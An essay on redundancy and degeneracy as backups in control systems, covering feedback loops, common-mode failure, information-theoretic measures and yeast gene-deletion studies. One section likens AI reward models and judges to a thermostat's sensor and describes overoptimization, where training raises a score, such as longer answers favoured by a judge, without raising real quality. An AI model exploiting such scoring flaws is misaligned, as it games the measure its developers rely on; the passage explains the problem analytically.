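# Degeneracy and redundancy: when backup protects a control system and when shared failure defeats it

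## Control, failure and the idea of a backup

A backup is a part that can do a job when the part that normally does it stops working. Airliners carry several airspeed sensors, hospitals keep emergency generators, and a person who loses one kidney can usually live on with the other. Engineers mostly get this protection from redundancy, which means having more parts able to do a job than the job needs. The spare parts are usually identical. Living things have identical spares too, but they also rely on degeneracy, which means having structurally different parts that can do the same job in some conditions and behave differently in others. With either kind of backup, a single cause can sometimes stop all of them at once, such as the failure of a shared power supply, a bad batch of fuel, or the same mistake in every copy of a program. The number of backups therefore isn't enough to determine how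 safe a system is. Biologists, nuclear engineers and programmers have all had to work out what must be true of backups for having more of them to make a system safer, and people who train AI systems on more than one score now face a version of the same problem.

### Feedback loops

Many systems that need backups are control systems, which hold a quantity near a wanted value despite disturbances from its surroundings. In room heating, for example, a thermometer inside the thermostat measures the air temperature, and a small circuit compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen. If the room is too cold, the circuit switches on the furnace. The warmer air then changes the thermometer's reading, which closes the loop. Temperature is the sensed variable, the thermometer is the sensor, the circuit is the controller and the furnace is the actuator. Engineers call this negative feedback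 because the actuator counteracts the changes the sensor detects.

The body controls its temperature in a similar way. Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015), in *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, describe a loop with five parts: a sensor, a set point (the target value), an error detector that compares the two, a controller that determines the response, and effectors, the physiologists' term for actuators. For body temperature, the sensors are in the skin and in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that also acts as the control centre. The effectors are the skin's blood vessels, which widen or narrow to change how much heat escapes; its sweat glands, which cool the body; and the skeletal muscles, which warm it by shivering. So even this textbook loop can change body temperature in several quite different ways.

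The thermostat comparison has limits. A household thermostat typically switches the furnace fully on or off, whereas Modell and colleagues stress that the body's control signals run all the time and vary in strength. The body's set point also moves, as in a fever or over the course of a day, and in most cases physiologists do not know which cells or molecules produce it. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, recalls having thought the thermostat version, with a single controller in the hypothalamus receiving signals from sensors, very easy to teach, but the system is not unified, as the article's title indicates. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* goes further and disputes set points for blood calcium and glucose. These arguments concern where the target comes from and how many controllers there are, but a body still has to sense its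 temperature to correct it.

A feedback loop can only regulate what it senses. The body can hold blood pressure steady because the artery walls contain pressure sensors. Heart rate has no sensor of its own, according to Modell and colleagues, and the nervous system speeds the heart up or slows it down to regulate blood pressure. More precisely, a loop holds its sensor's reading steady. If afternoon sun warms a thermostat, the furnace stays off and the room gets cold, even though every part is working as designed.

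### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a part, and a failure is the wrong output or lost function that the defect causes. Much of the vocabulary of reliable computing comes from a 2004 article by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which places error between fault and failure. A fault produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system, and the error causes a failure only if it reaches the output, which many errors never do. A fault can also lie dormant for years. For example, a line of code that mishandles leap days does no harm until 29 February.

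The chain then repeats one level up. A sensor's failure is a fault in the aircraft that carries it, which may or may not make the aircraft fail. Backups exist to stop the chain there, so that the whole system keeps working when a part fails.

Other fields use terms such as "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that these terms have no consistent meaning across standards. It follows a standard that partly reverses the order, so that an error, such as a programmer's mistake, comes first and appears in the software as a fault.

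Sources differ on whether a broken backup has failed before it is needed. The safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts a component as failed as soon as it becomes incapable of functioning, whether or not anyone needs it at that moment. A standby generator with a dead starter motor has therefore already failed, even if the main power supply is working. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the same generator contains a dormant fault. Either way, nobody finds out until a test or a power cut, so a plant that is supposed to have two working generators may have had only one for months. Backups that take over automatically can make this worse. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system that routinely covers for its faulty parts can hide the gradual loss of its spares, so in practice designers also add some means of detecting errors.

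### Robust to what?

Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that a claim of robustness has to name the system, the property that should stay the same, the set of disturbances, and some measure of how nearly the property stays the same. People often call a whole system robust without naming these, which makes the claim almost meaningless. For example, a system that runs on very little fuel is robust to a fuel shortage, but it may be fragile to the loss of a single part because its designers cut back on spare parts.

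Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, makes the same demand and works through an example from the early telephone network. Long-distance lines in the 1920s needed amplifiers, and the vacuum tubes inside them drifted so much that somebody had to readjust the equipment every hour. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a way round this: feed part of the output back and subtract it from the input. Call the input u, the output y, the amplifier's raw gain A, and the fraction fed back β. Then

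y = A(u − βy), which rearranges to y/u = A/(1 + Aβ).

When Aβ is much larger than 1, the right-hand side is very nearly 1/β and barely depends on A. If A is 100,000 and β is 0.1, the amplifier multiplies its input by 9.999. If the tubes age and A falls by half, it multiplies by 9.998, a change too small to hear on the telephone. But if β rises by 10%, the gain drops to about 9.1. Black's circuit is therefore robust to changes in the tubes but fragile to changes in the resistors that set β. This is an excellent trade-off, because accurate resistors are much easier to make than accurate high-gain amplifiers.

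Khammash finds the same pattern in a gene whose protein represses it. This feedback reduces the effect of a 1% change in the production rate on the protein level from 1% to about 0.22%. In exchange, the protein level becomes sensitive to how steeply the repression sets in, which there is less reason to expect will vary. In a model of stem cells replenishing a tissue, stronger feedback damped slow disturbances better but amplified medium-speed ones more. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* treats it as settled engineering knowledge that feedback cannot protect against every possible disturbance.

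An identical backup pump can take over when a bearing seizes in the main pump, but a power cut stops both if they share an electrical supply. Alderson and Doyle call redundancy "a limited and blunt tool" and argue that spares help against unreliable components but do nothing against a hostile environment. That seems right for identical spares but is too sweeping for spares that differ, because a change in the surroundings that disables one may leave another working.

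### Copies, alternatives and shared causes

*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, uses a twin-engine boat as its example of redundancy, and sails and oars as its example of degeneracy. Either engine can bring the boat home if the other breaks down, but dirty fuel from a shared tank can stop both. In calm weather the sails are useless, but the crew can still row. Oars are a poor substitute for a sail on a long passage, though, and the crew has to know how to use both.

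In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) use "redundancy" only for identical components with identical functions. They say that it protects against a very specific kind of variation, in which a part breaks or demand rises and the system needs more of the same. Degenerate parts overlap only partly in what they can do. Because they differ somewhat, they also have somewhat different weaknesses, and one disturbance is less likely to threaten all of them. They can still fail together if they depend on the same thing, as sails and oars both depend on the hull.

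Machines can also be degenerate. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, contrast computer disk arrays that keep identical copies with Darwin X, a robot whose controller imitates parts of a rodent's brain. Darwin X navigated with a camera, whiskers, a compass and a laser range finder. When the researchers disabled one or more of these senses, the robot's behaviour stayed stable because the remaining senses still gave it enough information to locate itself.

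Engineers have a deliberate version of this called design diversity, in which they build the backup parts differently so that the parts do not share design faults. Avižienis and colleagues explain that running the same computation on several identical channels assumes that hardware components fail independently. That is reasonable for wear and chance damage, but a design mistake is present in every copy, so the input that triggers it in one will trigger it in the rest. An exception is the kind of fault that Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, which depends on a rare combination of timing and internal state. Retrying on the same design often works for these faults, because the combination does not recur.

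A common-mode failure occurs when several backup parts fail together because of something they share. Nuclear engineers more often call this a common-cause failure, and the IAEA reserves "common mode" for the narrower case in which the parts also fail in the same way. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket suffered a common-mode failure even in this narrower sense. In the account that Alderson and Doyle quote, a software fault crashed the main flight computer shortly after launch, and the system switched to its backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The code responsible came from the older Ariane 4 and was not needed in that phase of the flight.

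### Multiplying small numbers

The case for backups rests on a rule of probability. If two failures are independent, the chance of both happening is the product of their separate chances. If two such parts each fail once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the part has to work), both fail on the same demand once in a million. Adding a third reduces the rate to once in a billion. Two ordinary parts can therefore provide a level of reliability that may be impossible to achieve with one.

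Everything hangs on the word "independent". It means that learning of the first part's failure leaves the odds on the second exactly where they were, at one in 1,000. Without that, the correct rule is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If the second part fails in one out of every ten cases where the first one does, the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Testing the parts one at a time will not reveal this, because each still fails once in 1,000 demands, as specified. The problem is entirely in the timing of the failures. Avižienis and colleagues list this among the standard ways fault tolerance falls short, with common-mode failures occurring where the designers had assumed independent ones.

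### Reward as a sensor reading

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. Each output receives a score, called the reward signal, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For some tasks a simple program can supply the score, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. No simple program can check whether an answer is helpful or honest, so developers use substitutes. A reward model is a second AI system trained to predict human preferences as a score, typically from many comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers. A judge is a language model that developers ask to grade outputs, often against written criteria.

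All of these play the thermometer's role in the feedback loop. Developers want good answers, but training responds to a reading that stands in for them, much as a furnace responds to the thermometer whatever the room's actual temperature. A faulty reading therefore pushes training in the wrong direction, just as afternoon sun on a thermostat keeps the furnace off in a cold room.

The comparison understates the problem, though. A thermostat stops heating when the room reaches a chosen temperature, while training usually pushes the score upward for as long as it runs. More importantly, a thermostat doesn't alter the furnace, but training changes the system it controls. A heating engineer who rearranged the ducts every night and kept any change that raised the thermometer's reading might well end up with a vent pointing straight at the thermometer, without planning it or even noticing. In the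 same way, if a judge gives slightly higher marks to longer answers, training will tend to produce longer answers, whether or not they are better.

Overoptimization occurs when a score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. It is hard to catch partly because the two often rise together early in training.

A natural response is to add backups by using several reward models or judges instead of one. If each wrongly approves one bad answer in 1,000, the product rule suggests that two together would approve only one in a million. That figure requires the judges to make their mistakes independently and the bad answers to turn up more or less at random. Training does not produce bad answers at random, because it favours whatever scores well, including any bad answer that both judges wrongly approve.

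## Degeneracy: different structures, one function

Degeneracy is usually defined as the ability of different structures to perform the same function, a definition that comes from Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally's *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). The word does not imply decay. Physicists call distinct states degenerate when they have the same energy, and geneticists took up the term in the 1950s for the genetic code, in which several "words" of DNA specify the same amino acid. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives an example from metabolism. Cells can break down glucose by two pathways, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, and either can substitute for the other if necessary, although their overall effects on the cell differ.

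### Copies, versatile parts and partial overlap

Whitacre and Bender distinguish degeneracy from several ideas easily confused with it by asking what each part does in each context. Two identical screwdrivers are purely redundant because they do the same thing in every context. A penknife can cut string, open letters and tighten a screw, which they call functional plasticity. This alone provides no backup, since losing the penknife means losing all its uses. Partial redundancy means only that several parts can do the same job, whatever else they do.

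Degeneracy combines functional plasticity with partial redundancy. A screwdriver and a chisel will both open a tin of paint, but neither does the other's usual job well.

Whitacre and Bender think this partial overlap lets spare capacity for one job help with another, even when no single part can do both. They call this networked buffering. Suppose one clerk can work at the counter or in the post room, and another can work in the post room or on the telephones. If calls surge while the counter is quiet, the first clerk can move to the post room, which frees the second for the telephones. Longer chains work in the same way, and the number of possible chains grows quickly with the number of overlapping parts. If the clerks came in matched pairs with no overlap between pairs, spare capacity in one pair could not help another.

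They tested the idea in a computer model of proteins, each with two regions that can bind target molecules. One set of systems contained duplicate proteins, and the other contained proteins that overlapped in only one of their two functions. Systems of both kinds had the same total number of functions. The overlapping systems coped better when the available targets changed, and their advantage grew with the size of the change and of the system. In the model, though, proteins move to unmet tasks without delay or retraining. The same chain of reassignments can also draw capacity away from other tasks. In the office, a large enough surge in calls will empty the counter, which separate teams would have kept staffed.

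### Codons, antibodies and a fly's nerves

The genetic code is the oldest example of degeneracy in biology. It has 64 three-letter words, called codons, and uses 61 of them to specify 20 amino acids. Six codons specify leucine, so a mutation that swaps one of these for another leaves the protein's sequence unchanged. The code can therefore absorb some copying errors, but it has no backup part in the sense that an aircraft has a backup sensor. If a mutation turns a leucine codon into a stop signal, the cell cannot use one of the other five leucine codons instead.

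Synonymous codons, too, are equivalent only in some conditions. Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel (2013), in *Environmental perturbations lift the degeneracy of the genetic code to regulate protein levels in bacteria*, cut the supply of particular amino acids to *E. coli*. Codons that had seemed interchangeable then differed by up to a hundredfold in the rate at which the bacteria made protein from them, although all six leucine codons still depend on leucine.

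Antibodies come closer to being backups because many kinds circulate in the blood at once. Each can bind several targets, and several different antibodies can bind any one target. Whether two antibodies have the same function depends on how the function is defined. If one stops a virus from entering cells and another only marks it for destruction, they share the function "bind the virus" but not "block entry". They are useful as a pair because they bind different sites, so a viral mutation that alters one site may leave the other intact. If they bound the same site, one mutation could make both useless, even if their structures were quite different.

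A case from the fruit fly shows how hard it can be to establish degeneracy by experiment. Fasciclin I is a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them stick to one another, while Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside the cell that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. The two are clearly not copies of each other. Elkins, Zinn and colleagues reported in 1990 that embryos lacking only one of them formed a nervous system without gross defects, but embryos lacking both had major defects, especially in the nerve fibre bundles that cross from one side of the body to the other.

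This result may reflect degeneracy, but it would also be expected if the two proteins contribute to a single process that can tolerate one weakness but not two. A car can usually stop with worn brakes or on a wet road but may crash with both, yet nobody would call the dry road a backup for the brakes. To show that one protein stands in for the other, an experimenter would need further evidence, such as extra fasciclin I making up for missing Abelson kinase. The finding that losing either protein does little also applies only to the embryo's nerves. Flies without Abelson kinase tend to die before or soon after they become adults, so the enzyme has other functions that fasciclin I does not cover.

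### Does selection need degeneracy, and does it produce it?

Edelman and Gally contrasted evolution with engineering. In Whitacre's retelling, engineers keep each component simple, give it one predetermined job and remove irrelevant interactions so that causes are easy to trace. They then add spares that behave predictably. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, whichever of their parts is responsible. It doesn't assign each part a job, and a part can come to contribute to several traits at once.

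This seems right as a description of tendencies, though engineers sometimes build deliberately different backups, and bodies contain some near-identical copies. Edelman and Gally went further and made two claims that need separate arguments: that degeneracy is a prerequisite for natural selection, and that it is an unavoidable product of selection.

Degeneracy isn't strictly a "prerequisite" for selection. The argument that it is starts from the fact that selection needs inherited differences between organisms. It then claims that these differences can build up only if many mutations do little harm. This is mostly true, since a population in which nearly every mutation killed its bearer would have little variety to select from. The last step, that degeneracy is what makes mutations harmless, is weak. A second, identical copy of a gene can also hide a mutation, and so can a feedback loop of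 the kind Black built into the amplifier. Selection can also act on a difference in fur colour whether or not the animal has two ways of making fur.

A weaker claim, that degeneracy helps evolution keep producing new traits, is more plausible. Whitacre's case for it rests on simulations of the same kind as the protein model. Systems built from duplicate proteins withstood mutations but could reach few new traits by further mutation. Systems built from partly overlapping proteins were also robust, and could reach many. Mutations can accumulate without visible effect in both, but when two parts differ outside the function they share, those hidden changes have more varied effects once conditions change. Whitacre concludes that degeneracy "may be a precondition of evolvability", the capacity to produce new heritable traits. The evidence is an abstract model, though. Whether degeneracy is a primary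 source of robustness in real organisms is unknown, according to Whitacre's table of the literature, even though large gene-deletion studies attribute much of that robustness to something other than duplicates.

The second claim, that selection inevitably produces degeneracy, has a better argument behind it. Selection acts on the performance of the whole organism, so two parts can contribute to the same trait. Accidental gene duplications supply identical copies, which later mutations make different. It is doubtful, though, that the overlap always persists. If a part matters only when another part fails, and this rarely happens, mutations that break it do almost no harm, and over many generations it should decay. A degenerate part has some protection because selection maintains it for a separate function, and the overlap survives as a side effect. That is a good reason to expect degeneracy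 to outlast pure duplication, but it does not make degeneracy inevitable. Bacteria that live permanently inside insect cells, for example, have lost large parts of their genomes, including many alternative pathways.

### Measuring overlap

Two years before Edelman and Gally's article, Edelman had worked with Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns on a way to put numbers on these ideas. Their paper, *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, or entropy, and two tosses have two. The mutual information between a group of elements A and an output O is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

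MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

Here H is entropy, and H(A, O) is the entropy of A and O together. A witness's report of a coin toss shares one bit with the toss if the witness is always right, and none if the witness guesses.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show whether the elements drive the output, the output drives the elements, or something else drives both. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman therefore injected random noise into one group of elements at a time in their simulated networks and measured how much information that group then shared with the output. Because the noise entered only through that group, any trace of it in the output had to be the group's effect.

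With all mutual information measured this way, the redundancy of a system X with n elements is

R = (sum of MI between each single element and O) − MI(X; O).

If each element contributes something separate, the individual contributions add up to the total and R is zero. If they repeat one another, the sum exceeds the total. The measure of degeneracy looks at groups of every size k from 1 to n:

D_N = sum over k of [average MI between groups of size k and O − (k/n) × MI(X; O)].

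The second term is the information a group would carry if information rose in a straight line with group size. D_N is therefore the sum, across group sizes, of the actual curve's height above that line.

The following example compares three systems, each with three elements that hold two random bits apiece. To keep the arithmetic simple, it leaves out the injected noise and uses ordinary mutual information. In the independent system, the elements hold six different bits, and the output is all six. In the second system, all three elements hold the same two bits, which are also the output. In the third, the output is three bits, a, b and c. One element holds a and b, another holds b and c, and the last holds c and a.

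| System | One element | Two elements | All three | R | D_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Overlapping | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For the copies, D_N is (2 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 2. For the overlapping elements, it is (2 − 1) + (3 − 2) + (3 − 3), which is also 2. The degeneracy score therefore distinguishes both systems from independent parts, but not from each other. R is higher for the copies, but an intermediate R could mean many things on its own. The difference is clearest in the column for two elements, where a second copy adds nothing to the first and a second overlapping element adds one bit.

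D_N can be well above zero even when the injected noise is included and no element does anything that the others don't. Suppose the output is the sum of three interchangeable elements plus some background noise, and the noise injected into each element has 15 times the variance of the background. Groups of one, two and three elements carry about 2.0, 2.5 and 2.8 bits, which gives a D_N of about 1.7.

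Copies have a positive D_N, and for a given amount of total information they score as high as any system can. This conflicts with a common reading of the measure. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026), a paper on the control of movement, describes a fully redundant system as one with high R and low D_N, on the assumption that the overlap among copies is proportional to the size of the group. But one element cannot overlap with itself, so a group of k copies contains only k − 1 repeats, and this small departure from proportionality makes the score positive.

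Larger systems of varied parts can have a higher D_N than copies because they can carry more information in total. For example, if four elements have two bits each and any two of them determine a four-bit output, D_N is 4, compared with 3 for four copies. This may be why Tononi and colleagues found low degeneracy in a network where every unit was connected to every other. If all the units affect the output in the same way, they carry little information in total. D_N can be useful for comparing networks if R and the total information are reported with it, because a high D_N alone doesn't show that the parts are different.

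Paclet and Duprat point out that R has its own problem, because it measures redundancy minus synergy, where synergy is information that appears only when elements are taken together. Suppose two elements both hold bit a, and each also holds a private bit. The output is a, plus a second bit recording whether the private bits match. Each element alone shares one bit with the output, and together they share two, so R is zero even though both hold a. R also doesn't show which elements are redundant. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, consider this a clear shortcoming, since anyone hoping to simplify or repair a network needs that information.

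Calculating D_N is harder still, because a network of 100 elements has about 10^30 possible groups. In *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) tried the measure on simulated gene networks with only ten on-off nodes. At first, cutting connections raised the degeneracy score when it should have lowered it. This was probably because isolated nodes had stopped changing, and the measure could not distinguish a node that held steady because others compensated from one that was disconnected. When Kocaoglu and Alexander gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, the score fell as they cut connections. Some individual simulations still gave negative values, which have no clear biological meaning.

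Edelman and Gally suspected that degeneracy and complexity go together. In *Entropy, mutual information, and systematic measures of structured spiking neural networks*, Li and Li (2019) proved that a highly degenerate network of their simplified neurons must also be complex, though a complex network need not be degenerate. Complexity here means that the activity of different parts is statistically interdependent, so the theorem bears less on how intricate organisms are than it might seem to.

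### Degeneracy as uncertainty

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, define both terms quite differently. Active inference is a theory in which the brain has a model of how hidden causes produce its sensations, and revises its beliefs about those causes as sensations arrive. Let P be the beliefs before an observation and Q the beliefs after it. Sajid and colleagues define degeneracy as the entropy of Q, meaning how uncertain the brain remains about the cause. Redundancy is the distance the beliefs had to move from P to Q, which statisticians call the complexity cost. The two are linked by an equation:

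redundancy = cost − degeneracy,

where the cost is the average surprise, under the earlier beliefs P, of the causes that Q now favours.

Their example is lifting a cup, which either hand can do. Suppose the model initially gives each hand a probability of one half. If the only observation is that the cup went up, both hands remain equally likely, so degeneracy is one bit, the cost is one bit and redundancy is zero. If the observation shows that the right hand did it, degeneracy drops to zero and redundancy rises to one bit. If the model had started 90% confident in the right hand, redundancy would have been about 0.15 bits after the same observation.

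The two sets of definitions differ in substance. Tononi and colleagues' degeneracy requires overlap between elements, so a degenerate system must also have some redundancy. Under Sajid and colleagues' definitions, each extra bit of degeneracy removes one bit of redundancy if the cost stays fixed. The two measures of degeneracy can also respond differently to damage. Sajid and colleagues expected harmful cuts to a simulated brain network to increase both degeneracy and redundancy, with redundancy increasing more. But after Kocaoglu and Alexander corrected the 1999 measure for silent nodes, cutting connections generally lowered it.

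The entropy definition has a more basic drawback for judging backups: it counts alternatives whether or not they differ. Two identical pumps in a sealed room give one bit of degeneracy if the only evidence is that water came out. Poor eyesight can also raise the figure, by making it harder to see which hand lifted a cup, without improving anyone's ability to lift it. Sajid and colleagues were trying to describe how a brain keeps its options open while explaining its sensations, and the definition suits that purpose. But applying it to pumps would be a mistake, as would taking a high value as evidence that the alternatives will fail separately.

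### Same structure, same function, according to whom?

All of these definitions face the objection that "different structure" and "same function" depend on how closely one looks. No two nerve cells are exactly alike, so when examined in enough detail, almost everything in a body is structurally different, and the word "degenerate" excludes hardly anything. Paclet and Duprat illustrate the problem with a neuron that receives signals from four others. If any one signal is strong enough to make it fire, a recent review calls the four inputs redundant. If the signals are weaker and unequal, so that only some combinations make it fire, the review calls those combinations degenerate. The four input cells are the same in both cases, and only the strengths of their connections differ. Whether that counts as a difference in structure depends on where one draws the boundary of a part.

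Function is just as hard to define. Cattaert and colleagues built a model in which 12 simulated neurons move an elbow using two muscles and feedback from sensors in the muscles and tendons. Without the tendon feedback, which reports force, the model could still move the elbow smoothly, but more slowly. It no longer produced the three-burst pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements. Whether the tendon signal is essential therefore depends on whether the function is defined as moving the arm smoothly or as producing that pattern.

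Paclet and Duprat reply that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a disturbance, and that asking about it makes no sense until all three are specified. They compare it to solubility. Salt dissolves in water and hardly at all in oil, so "soluble" is incomplete without naming the liquid. Once the liquid is named, the answer is a matter of fact. Similarly, two crab nerve circuits that produce the same rhythm respond differently to a hormone and alike to a sensory signal. Degeneracy can also change over time, since two groups of muscle fibres may be interchangeable during a movement lasting a few hundred milliseconds but not after weeks of different use.

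The reply works, but it means that researchers can establish degeneracy only by changing the conditions and seeing whether the parts respond differently. Listing parts that look different is not enough, nor is finding many ways to produce the same result under normal conditions. The reply also leaves a problem for control systems, because the 1999 measures assume an output that sends nothing back, while in a feedback loop the output returns as the next input. Paclet and Duprat propose calculating D_N twice for such a system, once with muscle activity as the output and once with the resulting movement, and treating the difference as the body's own contribution. They have not yet carried out the measurement.

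## Do organisms survive damage through copies or through different routes?

The most direct way to find out whether a part has a backup is to remove it and see what happens. Geneticists have done this with almost every gene in baker's yeast. Neuroscientists have run a similar test on a small nerve circuit in crabs, heating, cooling or acidifying the circuit until its rhythm fails.

### Deleting one gene at a time

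Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. More than 80% of them can be deleted one at a time without killing the cell, and most of these deletions barely slow its growth in rich food. Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003) weighed two explanations in *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*. The deleted gene may have a duplicate that does the same job, or the cell may get the same result through a different set of genes.

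Gu (2023), a member of that team, describes the method in *Evolution of Genetic Robustness*. The team used growth measurements for 4,706 yeast strains, each lacking one gene, in five foods based on sugar, alcohol, glycerol or lactate. A strain's fitness was its growth relative to the average across all strains, so 1.0 meant average growth. A deletion counted as harmless, or nearly so, only if fitness stayed above 0.95 in all five foods. The team added 1,060 genes whose deletion kills the cell and dropped genes with no known function. That left 1,147 duplicates, each with at least one recognisable relative in the genome, and 1,275 singletons, which have none.

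| Effect of deleting the gene | Duplicates | Singletons |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 64.3% | 39.5% |
| Moderate or strong | 23.3% | 31.5% |
| Lethal | 12.4% | 29.0% |

Deletions were also more often harmless when the gene had a close relative than when it had only a distant one. In 98 pairs of duplicates, deleting one gene had a clearly different effect from deleting the other, and in 72 of those pairs, losing the more active gene harmed the cell more. Both results make sense if the surviving gene compensates for the lost one.

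The team took the gap of 24.8 percentage points as a lower bound on what duplicates contribute, equivalent to 23% of all the harmless deletions in the data. If every harmless deletion of a duplicate were harmless because a related gene compensated, the share would be 59%, so the data leave a wide range.

The 23% figure may not be a true lower bound. Genes that a cell badly needs may be less likely to duplicate, in which case duplicates would be safer to lose even if they never covered for each other. Two duplicates may also have divided their ancestor's work, so that each matters in fewer conditions. Gu argues that the figure is more likely to be too low. Some singletons may have relatives too distant to recognise, and some deletions may be harmless only because none of the five foods required the gene, not because the cell has a backup.

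In 2000, Andreas Wagner had instead credited interactions among unrelated genes with most of the robustness. If duplicates provide backup, a deletion should do least harm where the surviving gene is most similar to the lost one, but Wagner found no significant relationship between similarity and harm in 45 duplicated yeast genes. Gu suspects that the sample was too small, and the pattern did appear in the larger data set. In 2005 Wagner made the more moderate claim that "distributed robustness" is at least as important as duplication. This means that many different parts contribute to each function, so the system can carry on without one of them.

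The 2003 figures are compatible with this, since nearly 40% of singletons are harmless to lose. In *Alternative routes and mutational robustness in complex regulatory networks*, Wagner and Wright (2007) traced the connections in two large gene-regulation networks and 15 signalling networks, and found that a regulator usually had several paths to its target. But a path on a wiring diagram may be too weak to replace another, or may do something different when the cell uses it, and a second deletion is needed to find out.

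### Deleting two genes at once

If one gene covers for another, losing both should be much worse than losing either one alone. Geneticists call two genes synthetically lethal if the cell survives the loss of either one but dies when it loses both. They call the pair synthetically sick if deleting both slows growth more than expected from the single deletions. They usually calculate the expected growth by multiplying the effects of the two single deletions. If each deletion alone leaves growth at 90% of normal, both together should leave it at 81%, and a result of 30% would mean that the genes interact.

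A hidden backup should produce an interaction of this kind, but the interaction can have other causes. Both genes may support one process that can tolerate a single weakness, as with the two fly proteins. Or one gene may be needed only when the other is lost. The yeast genes *IRE1* and *HAC1* switch on a response to badly folded proteins, and deleting either has no measurable effect on growth in rich food. Deleting one of them together with a gene that helps proteins fold is very harmful, because the cell then has more badly folded proteins and can't switch on its response to them. *IRE1* and *HAC1* help the cell cope with the loss of the folding gene, but they aren't spare copies of it.

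The test is more convincing for duplicates, because their common ancestry is a reason to expect them to do the same job. Ihmels, Collins and colleagues (2007) applied it in *Backup without redundancy*, using two sets of double-deletion measurements. One covered genes of the endoplasmic reticulum, where the cell folds many of its proteins, and the other genes that maintain and copy chromosomes. The sets included 300 singletons and 90 genes with exactly one duplicate. Deletion was harmless for 67% of the duplicates and 47% of the singletons, so about 17 more duplicates were harmless than the singleton rate would give. Of the 59 harmless duplicates, 17 were synthetically sick or lethal with their partner.

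The match suggests that backup by the partner accounts for the whole excess. It also held in each data set separately, although the excess was 26 percentage points in one and 14 in the other. At least for these genes, this is good evidence against the idea that duplicates are safer to lose merely because they were less important to begin with. The partner apparently does not explain why the other 42 duplicates were harmless to lose.

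This is the basis of the often-cited estimate that duplicates explain about 25% of yeast's robustness to gene loss. Ihmels and colleagues showed that the excess was a good measure of backup in their sample. From this they inferred, without counting backups across the genome, that the genome-wide figure based on the excess, 23%, was about right. Assuming instead that 29% of all harmless duplicates have a working backup, as in the sample (17 of 59), gives about 17% for the 2003 data. The 25% estimate is therefore rough, but both methods put the contribution of duplicates well below half.

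Many of the remaining genes may be like the car heater, so different routes don't necessarily explain them. In the data of Ihmels and colleagues, single deletions in five environments slowed growth for only 30–40% of genes, but 80–90% had at least one harmful interaction with another deletion. Many such interactions involve unrelated genes. According to *The Role of Protein Interactions in Mediating Essentiality and Synthetic Lethality*, about half of the genes in yeast's synthetically lethal pairs are singletons, which have no duplicate. Some of the unrelated pairs will be alternative routes and others will be like the sprinklers and wiring, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many are of each kind.

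### How good a backup is a duplicate?

The 17 backed-up genes had about as many interactions with other genes as any gene in the sample, whereas a gene whose partner could replace it completely would have only one harmful interaction, with that partner. In separate tests with 51 drugs and environments, losing a backed-up gene did at least as much harm, on average, as losing other genes. The partners could therefore compensate for their loss in rich food but often not in harder conditions.

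Most of these backups are degenerate by the usual definition. They began as copies, but mutations have made them different, and their functions now overlap only in some conditions. Even duplicates therefore can't be sorted neatly into copies or different routes.

Yeast's histone genes are closer to true copies. Histones are the proteins that DNA winds around, and the cell needs them in large amounts. Ihmels and colleagues studied two pairs of histone genes in which both members specify the same protein. In rich food, either gene can compensate for the loss of the other, but cells that have lost one are vulnerable to many further gene deletions. This may be because the second gene is there to supply more of the protein, so it is a spare only when one gene can make enough.

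In *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010) examined about 500 pairs of duplicate genes and found that two genes must overlap in function before either can back up the other. They disagreed with earlier studies, which had reported surprisingly little overlap between such pairs. The disagreement is partly about degree, because two genes can share enough function for one to keep the cell growing in a nutrient-rich medium without the other, yet still behave differently in most other tests.

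*Preservation of genetic and regulatory robustness in ancient gene duplicates* (2014) describes an experiment that let mutations accumulate instead of deleting genes. Researchers grew five lines of yeast with defective DNA repair for about 2,200 generations. They restarted each line from a single colony every two or three days, which weakened natural selection and allowed harmful mutations to persist. By the end, 7.1% of duplicates had a mutation that changed their protein, compared with 5.5% of singletons. This suggests that cells tolerate damage to duplicates better, but the difference is modest. It came mainly from genes that had duplicated individually or in small groups. Genes left over from an ancient duplication of the whole genome were not significantly more tolerant than singletons.

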